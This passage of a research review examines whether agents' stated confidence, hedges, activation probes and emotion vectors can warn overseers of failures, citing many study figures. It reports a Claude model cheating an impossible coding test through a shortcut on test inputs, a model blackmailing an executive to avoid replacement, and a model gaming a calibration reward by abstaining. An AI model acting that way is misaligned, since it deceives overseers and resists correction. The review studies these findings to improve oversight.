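| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60 |
| 4 | Switch to combining the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55 |
| 5 | Read Bartels's Wikipedia page | 85 |
| 6 | Search for Nobel winners from his school | 90 |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95 |

An alarm for confidence below 80 would have gone off at the first step, and one for falling confidence would have gone off soon after. But the early scores were for searches that the agent then dropped, and the search that led to Bartels had the lowest score. High confidence can mislead in the same way when it is in a lead that later fails.

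The team detected switches with 24 text patterns that matched phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 hand-labelled runs, nearly every detected switch was real, but the patterns missed about a quarter of all real switches. An alarm that treats such phrases as hesitation could therefore fire just as an agent starts to recover.

The same phrases are also more common on hard questions. The team sorted GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. Runs on the hardest questions averaged 10.6 switches, compared with 3.2 on the easiest. A high switch count could therefore predict failure even if each switch improved the agent's chances.

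Whether changing direction helps an agent seems to depend on what it switches to. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label the search queries in BrowseComp runs. Agents succeeded most often when they investigated specific candidates and changed direction frequently. Those that investigated candidates but rarely changed direction succeeded only 25% of the time, and those that frequently changed direction without a specific candidate succeeded 26% of the time. A phrase like "let me try something else" doesn't show whether the agent is moving to a new candidate or to another vague search.

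To show that switching weakens the signal, *Last Step Matters* compares confidence just before an agent's last switch with confidence five steps after it. The AUROC rose from 0.49–0.57 before the switch to 0.74–0.82 after it, on hard, medium and easy questions alike. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the rise, but timing might, because the later measurement is also nearer the end of the run, where the signal improves anyway. A stronger test would compare runs with and without switches at the same point.

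Agents also don't always switch approaches when they should. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which AI reviews of the agents' work were repeatedly negative. The agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its approach. One failed to build a detector, argued that no such detector could exist, and wrote a paper about the negative result. The setup required a paper, which may have encouraged this. Early doubt might be a better warning for agents that persist like this, but two projects are too few to tell.

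### Coding tasks

Search agents can drop a bad idea at little cost because reading a web page changes nothing. A coding agent that deletes a file or rewrites a function has to live with the result. The team therefore expected early confidence to be more informative in TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The AUROC of stated confidence was indeed higher:

| Point in the run | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
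|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the way | 0.674 | 0.660 | 0.760 |
| Halfway | 0.655 | 0.717 | 0.781 |
| 70% of the way | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.781 |
| End | 0.851 | 0.789 | 0.866 |

On the research benchmarks, GLM-4.7 scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at intermediate points. Half of the TerminalBench runs contained a detected path switch, compared with 87% on BrowseComp.

But the frequency of switching can't be the whole explanation. GLM-4.7's early confidence was less informative on Humanity's Last Exam than on TerminalBench, even though a smaller share of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam (37%) contained a switch.

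Another possibility is that confidence mostly reflected the difficulty of the task from the start, not how the attempt was going. The scores in the table change little between 20% and 70% of the way through, as one would expect in that case. Confidence of this kind would help an overseer decide which tasks to give to a person, but it wouldn't show that a particular run had gone wrong.

To separate these explanations, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compares confidence across different tasks, across attempts at the same task, and across attempts at the same step of the same task. A small model trained to predict its own success could identify from the first step which household tasks it would fail. It was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In recordings of earlier runs, step number and output length predicted success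 with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, without using confidence. The TerminalBench figures pool different tasks, so the same effects could account for much of them.

Results on larger software repairs are less encouraging. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second copy of the model read each run up to the quarter, half and three-quarter points, and estimated the chance of success at each. At the halfway point, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro.

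Kaddour and colleagues also measured how much the estimate drifted during each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%. Its estimate fell in 97% of runs, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would have flagged nearly all of them. The average fall was slightly larger in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38), although only 27 of Claude's runs succeeded. For the other two models, the size of the change was not significantly related to the outcome.

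Even the direction of drift varies between studies. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for their confidence after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that is easier than SWE-bench Pro. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 became more doubtful in the SWE-bench Pro test. The second copy of Opus in that test was told to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered its estimates. The studies also used different models and tasks, so a baseline for normal drift has to match the model, task and prompt.

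### Reading the agent's behaviour instead

An agent's actions can reveal problems that its confidence scores don't. In *Last Step Matters*, a newer model, GLM-5.1, read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and judged the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. GLM-5.1 couldn't see later steps or the correct answer.

| AUROC by share of the run completed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
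|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.680 | 0.727 | 0.767 | 0.806 |
| Stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.701 | 0.933 |

The outside model did better at every point before the end. Halfway through, though, it would still rank a successful run as riskier than a failed one about a third of the time. Some of its advantage may come from question difficulty, because hard questions produce more failed searches. The test covers one pair of models on one benchmark, and the team did not check whether simply counting failed searches would work as well.

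### Restarting compared with pausing to reflect

An overseer can act on low confidence during a run or wait until the agent finishes. *Last Step Matters* compares a method for each approach.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUQ, the mid-run method. At each step, the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts. If that confidence is below a threshold, the agent pauses and drafts several alternatives that address those doubts. It chooses one based on how often that alternative recurs and how confident the agent is in it, then continues the run.

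*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the other method, in which the agent finishes the task and then states its confidence in its answer. If its confidence is too low, it starts the whole task again, for up to ten attempts. In the version the team tested, each new attempt also includes an instruction to give a different answer from the earlier ones.

Restarting was more accurate than AUQ for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three research benchmarks. Its accuracy also kept rising as the team allowed more attempts. This fits the AUROC results, since the restart decision uses confidence when it is most informative.

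Part of the benefit comes from trying again. In the original tests by Ou and colleagues, restarting raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 54.5%, with an average of 3.9 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts, which ignores confidence, reached 47.5%. Ruling out earlier answers can also prevent the agent from returning to a right answer it doubted. On BrowseComp-zh, restarting from scratch raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 51.1% on the first attempt to 59.2%, but forbidding its earlier answers raised it to only 54.3%.

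The original results for AUQ look much better than the reproduction. AUQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% in simulated household tasks and from 29.3% to 42.9% in a simulated online shop. Reflexion, which retries a task after noting lessons from failed attempts, reached 67.9% and 30.7%. But Reflexion doesn't use stated confidence to decide when to retry, so this comparison doesn't show how AUQ would do against BrowseConf.

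The household results include enough detail to apply Vasudev and colleagues' formula for when intervention pays. AUQ succeeded on 14.3% of tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, and failed on 3.6% that it had completed. The ordinary agent's failure rate *p* was 36.4%, so the share of failures rescued was *r* = 14.3 / 36.4 = 39%, and the share of successes ruined was *d* = 3.6 / 63.6 = 6%. At those rates, AUQ pays when the agent would fail more than

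*d* / (*r* + *d*) = 6 / (39 + 6) = 13%

of the time. The equivalent figure in Vasudev and colleagues' pilot, also on household tasks, was 82%. Mid-run intervention is therefore not always harmful, and pausing to reconsider a step may disrupt good work less than undoing it.

The reproduction may have put AUQ at a disadvantage by using a confidence threshold of 80. Zhang and colleagues used 85 by default and 95 for research tasks, and they warn that 80 catches only obvious errors. In one of their household tests, where the agent could see only recent steps, success was 72.9% with a threshold of 80 and 88.6% with 95. But raising the threshold might not help as much on BrowseComp. Across the three research benchmarks, confidence was already below 90 at the halfway point in about 93% of runs, so the agent would pause almost constantly.

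The original paper also offers little evidence that pausing helps partway through a search. In its research test, AUQ reviewed only the initial plan, before any searching began. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the finished reports' quality score from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100.

Reflection triggered by an agent's stated confidence can also distort that confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more after reflection in runs that went on to fail than in those that succeeded. Successful agents tended to start out confident, while some failing agents convinced themselves that a wrong plan was right. An overseer who sees confidence jump from 50 to 90 after reflection can't assume that the agent has solved its problem.

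A better trigger might still make mid-run intervention worthwhile for research agents. *RIVO* (Li, Huang and Yu, 2026) combines the model's internal signals with a small trained model that predicts when an agent should change direction. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, redirecting agents mid-run raised the success rate from 32.3% to 36.1% for one agent and from 31.7% to 34.0% for another. The paper does not compare this method with restarting after a low-confidence answer.

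## Internal signals that the wording may not show

An agent's stated confidence was of little use in predicting the outcome until its run was nearly over, and most wrong answers came without an unprompted hedge. Much of what a model computes never appears in its text, so an overseer who can inspect that internal activity might find an earlier or more reliable warning.

### How a probe works

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations or the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number *h* by a fixed weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

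score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

For three activations of 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and *b* = −1, the score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.5 and the probability is 62%. To find the weights, researchers run the model on many prompts, record its activations and label each prompt with what happened. A program then adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

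Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They set each probe's threshold so that at least 90% of its predictions above it were right on a separate set of examples. Below the threshold, the probe made no prediction.

The probes gave early warning of several behaviours. One predicted whether the model would refuse, and more than 90% of its predictions were right. It made a prediction for 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, but for only about 15% in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Probes for low-confidence answers typically made a prediction for about 4% of prompts.

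None of this shows that internal signals can warn of errors. Ashok and May report that their probes failed to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, which they attribute to the model lacking the knowledge needed to tell. The probes also did worse on longer outputs, which is a problem for monitoring long sessions.

A probe that predicts errors still has to outperform simpler signals. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore tests whether hidden states improve error prediction beyond what solution length and token probability provide. It also compares right and wrong answers to the same question to rule out the effect of question difficulty.

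Access is another obstacle, because users of commercial models usually can't record activations. For those models, the developer would have to run the probe.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built probes for 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 1,200 in all, in which a character experiences that emotion. The team then took three steps:

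1. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results for all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
3. They removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral transcripts, so that the result would depend less on features unrelated to emotion.

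This produces an emotion vector, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The reading for "desperate" at a given token is how far the model's activations point in that direction.

The readings depend on meaning as well as on individual words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, changing only the number, from a safe dose to a life-threatening one, raised the "afraid" reading and lowered the "calm" one. Readings taken just before a reply also predicted its tone, though only a few words ahead rather than several turns. They correlated at 0.87 with the average reading over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings taken at the end of the user's message.

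The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming text, including other people's emotions, rather than a lasting mood. The "desperate" reading rose when a user described an eviction notice, so an alarm based on it could go off during an ordinary request for help.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a coding task in which the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within a time limit too short to meet honestly. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" reading began low and rose after each failure. The model then noticed that all the test inputs shared a mathematical property, which allowed a shortcut that would not work on lists in general. The reading spiked when the model considered cheating this way, and fell once the shortcut passed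 the tests.

To test whether the vectors influence behaviour, the team then added them to the model's activations while it worked, a method called steering. On a set of similarly impossible coding tasks, the model cheated more often with the "desperate" vector added and less often with "calm".

The text didn't always show these internal changes. When the team reduced "calm", the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Increasing "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no visible emotion. A program that counted apologies or distressed words would have missed those runs.

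### From steering to prediction

Steering shows that these vectors can cause cheating, but an overseer needs to know how often cheating follows when the reading rises without steering, and how often the reading rises when nothing is wrong. The cases where the model cheated while sounding composed also came from steering, so they don't show how often this happens when the "desperate" reading rises without it.

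The rising reading on the summing task is closer to what an overseer would see, but it is only one example. The failed tests were also visible in the transcript, so counting them might have given the same warning. To be more useful than that count, the vector would have to distinguish a model that is about to cheat from one that has failed just as often but will keep trying honestly.

Anthropic nevertheless proposes monitoring the vectors during training and deployment. A spike in desperation or panic could prompt closer checks of the model's output. The company argues that this might work better than watching for specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations. But some of those situations are routine, such as a point deep into a coding session when the "desperate" reading rose as Claude noticed how much of its token budget it had used.

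A higher reading doesn't always mean a higher risk, either. In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering toward "desperate" raised that rate, but so did steering away from "nervous". Moderate steering toward "anger" also increased blackmail, while strong steering led the model to reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. An alarm triggered only by rising negative emotions would miss the fall in nervousness.

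Jhaveri and colleagues provide better evidence on prediction with the desperation probe they used on Gemma 3. Each standard deviation increase in the probe's reading was associated with a 31% rise in the odds of misbehaviour. If the readings with and without misbehaviour follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, which is far too weak for an alarm.

### The shape of uncertainty over a reasoning trace

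A more direct approach is to measure how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, did this for five small models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Two of their measures use the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens:

- **Entropy:** −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over every possible token. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them.
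- **Commitment:** *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token the model chose. It is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and close to zero when the model is nearly sure.

A third measure estimates how much the probability would change if the model's weights were slightly different. The team calculated all three measures for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gives six series of numbers per trace. They summarised each series by its slope, its linearity, and its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace.

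The slope is that of a straight line fitted to the series, the method Zollicoffer and colleagues used on hedge counts. Linearity, or *r*², is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. If uncertainty at five points is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the slope is −0.2 per step, and *r*² is 1 because the points lie exactly on a line. The values 1.0, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 have the same average, but their slope is only −0.09 and their *r*² is 0.16.

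A simple classifier then used the 30 features to predict whether the final answer was right:

| Model | AUROC, school mathematics (GSM8K) | AUROC, logic puzzles (ProntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The best result, 0.807, is higher than almost any figure for hedging. But the same model's profile was close to useless on the logic puzzles. The comparison also uses different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the result.

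With only the first 300 tokens, the AUROC on the mathematics problems reached 0.801. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a system could use this to abandon a poor attempt and start another. How early the warning comes depends on the length of the trace, since a short solution to a school problem may be nearly finished after 300 tokens. The 0.801 figure probably comes from Qwen 2.5, the only model that exceeded 0.8 on these problems with the full trace.

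Half of the 30 features would be unavailable in a live session because they measure uncertainty about a final answer that the model has not yet given. Losing them matters less than their number suggests, because the features based on the next token accounted for most of the predictive power.

Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and usually fell less steeply. The paper's abstract and detailed results both report this shallower decline, although its discussion states the opposite. In Llama 3.1, uncertainty followed a straight line more closely when the answer was right, but in the models trained to reason, it did so when the answer was wrong. An overseer would therefore have to train the classifier separately for each type of model.

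Sudden peaks are harder to interpret than the overall shape. When Qwen 3 had to say how much more likely one outcome of a die roll was than another, it wrongly chose a ratio instead of a difference, and one uncertainty measure rose at that point to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But the largest peaks in both the right and the wrong trace came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, so an alarm that responded to every peak would keep going off at changes of format.

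### How closely words match internal confidence

Internal signals would matter less if a model hedged exactly when it was unsure. Several studies test whether models do this, using agreement among repeated answers as the measure of internal confidence.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a widely used measure of the match. For an answer that makes one claim,

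faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is another model's rating of how likely the claim sounds from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. If ten of them contradict it, confidence is 0.5. A flat statement with a decisiveness of 1 then scores 0.5, while "I think it was 1961", with a decisiveness of perhaps 0.6, scores 0.9.

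The overall score gives equal weight to each level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on average, because its faithfulness equals its confidence. The five GPT and Gemini models in the study scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without being asked to express doubt, and none of them hedged. Instructions to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things. These models are now old, but today's leading models score little better.

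A low score could mean only that models use hedges differently from people. A model might write "perhaps" whenever its answers agree 80% of the time, which would be unusual but still informative. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this with 13 models on 11 question sets. The researchers calculated a model's average internal confidence when it used each phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase again.

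Within one set of questions, the typical error was 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers applied the averages to a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. The same phrase can therefore correspond to different levels of internal confidence in different sets of questions, just as it can correspond to different levels of accuracy.

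Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked their phrases across question sets came from treating "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dependable distinction is between hedging and not hedging, which suggests that an overseer would gain little from giving "possibly" more weight than "probably". However, the models were told to hedge when uncertain, so their unprompted hedges might behave differently.

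Internal signals also have weaknesses, since asking a model to describe its confidence can make its token probabilities less reliable. Terranova and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, for 23 versions of open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter had an average error of 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter. The error rose to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedge and gave examples.

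The advantage disappeared when the models had to write their own answers. In a smaller test with five models, Terranova and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.537 for average token probability and 0.490 for hedges, both of which are poor. Token probabilities in free text partly measure how predictable the phrasing is, so a fluent sentence can score high even if it contains a wrong fact. Calibration error doesn't show how well a signal would rank answers for checking, because a signal that is always 40 points too high can still rank right answers above wrong ones.

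### Hedging as a direction inside the model

The mismatch has a counterpart in the activations. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the internal basis of doubtful wording in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected the questions it answered with the most and the least doubtful wording, and averaged its activations at the last token of the questions in each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for "verbal uncertainty". Adding this direction during generation made the wording of answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more assertive. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

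The team compared verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among repeated answers. If every answer names the same city, semantic entropy is zero, even if the wording differs. For Llama 3.1, the correlation between the two measures was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA, a set of questions that are often about obscure subjects.

In this comparison, internal uncertainty, measured as semantic entropy, was no better on average than verbal uncertainty at detecting made-up answers. Both had an average AUROC of 0.67 across nine pairs of model and question set, and verbal uncertainty did better in five of them. Combining the two raised the average to 0.72, so each contains some information that the other lacks. But a model produced the verbal score by rating several answers to each question, and the prompts for those answers invited doubt.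 A count of hedges in one ordinary reply would probably do worse.

To avoid generating repeated answers, the team also tried using a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the question alone, before Llama 3.1 began its answer. The combined AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.75 on PopQA, but from 0.80 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.66 to 0.57 on NQ-Open, where the signal became little better than chance (0.50).

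Ji and colleagues also used the direction to make Llama 3.1 sound more doubtful when its semantic entropy was high. On average, confident wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% of all replies, and refusals rose from 19% to 28%. Right answers fell much less, from 48.5% to 46.4%. An overseer who saw only the extra hedges and refusals might conclude that the model had become less reliable, although most of the change was in how it expressed uncertainty.

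### Detecting that a model has settled

Some monitors try to detect when a model commits to an answer or a plan. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks the model's preference among a fixed set of possible answers before it states one. In eight cases in one test, this preference settled on the wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens before the model gave that answer. The preference predicted which answer the model would give, but not whether that answer would be correct.

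Even an agent's commitment to an action is hard to detect from a single sentence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) sorted the hidden states behind sentences of reasoning into clusters. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences in which an agent committed and 5.9% of other sentences at similar positions. The difference is real, but an alarm based on this cluster would miss 86% of commitments.

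Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, compared whole runs instead. They had Llama 3.1 70B attempt each of 100 research questions ten times with a search tool. They then measured how similar the hidden states were across the runs at the fourth step, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. When the hidden states were more similar, the runs tended to vary less in how many steps they took (*r* = −0.35). A monitor that used three partial runs identified the questions whose runs varied more, with an AUROC of 0.81.

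The 0.81 does not show success at predicting errors. Probes used to predict whether a run would be correct had AUROCs of only 0.34 to 0.56. Average similarity was 0.93 for questions that the agent consistently got wrong with much the same answer and 0.90 for those it usually got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Similarity also did not predict whether the runs would agree on an answer. On the harder half of the questions, it had almost no correlation even with the number of steps (*r* = −0.02).

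The monitor may also be indirectly measuring whether the runs had read the same pages. Overlap in the text they retrieved predicted variation better than the hidden states did (*r* = −0.63), and once the researchers accounted for that overlap, the hidden states added no significant predictive power. An overseer could measure the overlap from the transcripts alone, but would still need several runs of the same task.

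Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs more consistent but did not make it more accurate. In Mehta and Datta's experiment, its runs varied 28% less than after a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy was 90.8% with the commitment instruction and 90.2% with the neutral one. With neither instruction, accuracy was 92.3%.

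## How training can hide, inflate or improve the signal

A hedge that helps predict errors in one version of a model may not in the next, because developers keep training their models and wording is easier to change than accuracy. For example, retraining with 280 pairs of replies made Gemma's replies calmer.

The link between hedges and errors could weaken in three ways:

- Ordinary training changes the model's style, because the people or programs that grade its answers prefer firmer or more cautious wording.
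- A developer trains the model against the alarm, either on purpose or by penalising the sessions it flags.
- The model changes its wording because it has information that someone is monitoring it.

Direct evidence shows that ordinary training can increase or reduce hedging. The closest evidence on training against an alarm comes from systems that reward or penalise expressions of doubt for other reasons. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model hedges differently when it knows that an overseer is counting hedges. Tao and colleagues found that models can change their hedging when asked, but the concern that a model would do this unasked, to avoid an alarm, rests on analogy with other behaviour that changes under observation.

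### Fewer hedges or more hedges

Suppression and inflation damage an alarm differently. Take the earlier invented example, in which the alarm flags any answer with a hedge and 20% of answers are wrong. Suppose that training either removes the hedges from half of the flagged answers at random, or adds a meaningless hedge to 30% of all answers at random:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | AUROC |
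|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 43% | 0.70 |
| Half of hedged answers lose their hedges | 30% | 10% | 43% | 0.60 |
| 30% of answers gain a meaningless hedge | 72% | 44% | 29% | 0.64 |

When training suppresses the signal, the overseer misses more errors, though each alarm is as reliable as before. Inflating the signal catches more errors, but only because the alarm then flags half of all answers. Subtracting a session's baseline would cancel the average effect of the added hedges but not the extra random variation from turn to turn.

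### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common grading methods teach models to bluff. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. The team repeated the argument in *Nature* (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

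The same incentive can apply during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to a question and reinforces the ones that score best. When developers use it on school mathematics problems, any response without the right number gets a reward of zero, so the model gains nothing by abstaining.

This argument explains missing abstentions better than missing hedges. If the grader checks only the year, "I think it was 1961" gets the same score as "It was 1961." Training would suppress hedges in this way only if the grader also marked down doubtful wording.

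### Graders that mark down doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested models available in 2023. When prompted to express their certainty, base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than intensifiers, but versions trained on human feedback did the opposite.

Human raters showed only a slight bias against hedging. In the preference data examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. But a reward model, trained on such data to score text by how much people would like it, gave plain statements an average of 4.03, intensifiers 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The test used openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities, so the gap might be smaller for complete answers.

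Developers now often use a language model as the judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests five of them on answers that people had already marked right or wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to add hedges or intensifiers without changing the substance, and gave each judge a reference answer to check against. The table shows how often the judges accepted 844 correct answers by GPT-4:

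| Judge | Plain | With an intensifier | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Human graders barely reacted to hedges. In a test on 100 answers, their accuracy was 87.3% for plain wording and 87.0% for hedged wording.

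GPT-4o also accepted fewer of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged, 11.4% compared with 17.9% of the plain ones. Hedging therefore lowered the acceptance rate by 19 percentage points for right answers and 6.5 for wrong ones. Training a model on these judgments would favor dropping hedges in both cases, although the study did not train one.

The effect can be larger when a judge chooses between two answers, as happens when developers collect preference data. Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to only the stronger model's answers, that figure fell to 22.8%.

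These judges are all old, and larger ones were generally less biased. But GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4-turbo and reacted far more strongly to hedges, so developers can't assume that a newer judge will solve the problem.

### Training that adds hedges

Training on a judge's preferences can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that answers questions about images. The researchers trained it with direct preference optimisation, the method used to calm Gemma, on pairs of answers ranked by a model judge's ratings. After training, "appears to" occurred 2.1 times as often across three benchmarks, "seems to" 4.1 times as often and "possibly" 1.2 times as often. The share of responses with at least one hedge also rose on every benchmark.

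Some image-description benchmarks measure how often a model describes things that aren't in the image. A judge looking for such mistakes may penalize "there appears to be a dog" less than "there is a dog". Whether training suppresses or inflates hedges may therefore depend on the judge and the task, so an overseer can't correct for the effect without measuring it in the particular model.

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, found signs of inflation in the writing of newer models. He compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He separated markers that limit a claim or tie it to evidence, such as "might", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without doing either:

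| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed hesitancy | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Genuine markers | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |

Models used about twice as much performed hesitancy as either experts or non-experts, but their use of genuine markers fell between the two. They ended 24% of their essays without resolving the question, compared with 2.7% for experts and 8% for non-experts. Bakhshi suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" may be a habit of style.

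An alarm that counts only a few words, such as "might", "could" and "perhaps", would mostly find genuine markers and miss the doubling. An alarm that also counts remarks about how complex or unsettled a subject is would detect it.

The doubling may not come entirely from training. The prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers never received. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could have increased it. A language model labelled the markers, without a formal check against human coders. The study did not test whether essays with more performed hesitancy contained more errors.

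### Rewards for expressing doubt

If grading can discourage doubt, developers can change the grading. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

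which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering at 80% confidence earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should abstain. At 95%, it earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models for saying "I don't know" and varied the size of the reward. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The rate of "I don't know" therefore depends partly on the reward size the developer chose. If the rate rises after an update, an overseer can't assume that the questions have become harder.

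Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately can also teach it to give up instead of making an educated guess. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that sometimes did this by the end of such training, including in six of eight attempts at one example question. Giving up makes it easy to be accurate about confidence, because a model that offers no answer can safely report that it has no chance of being right.

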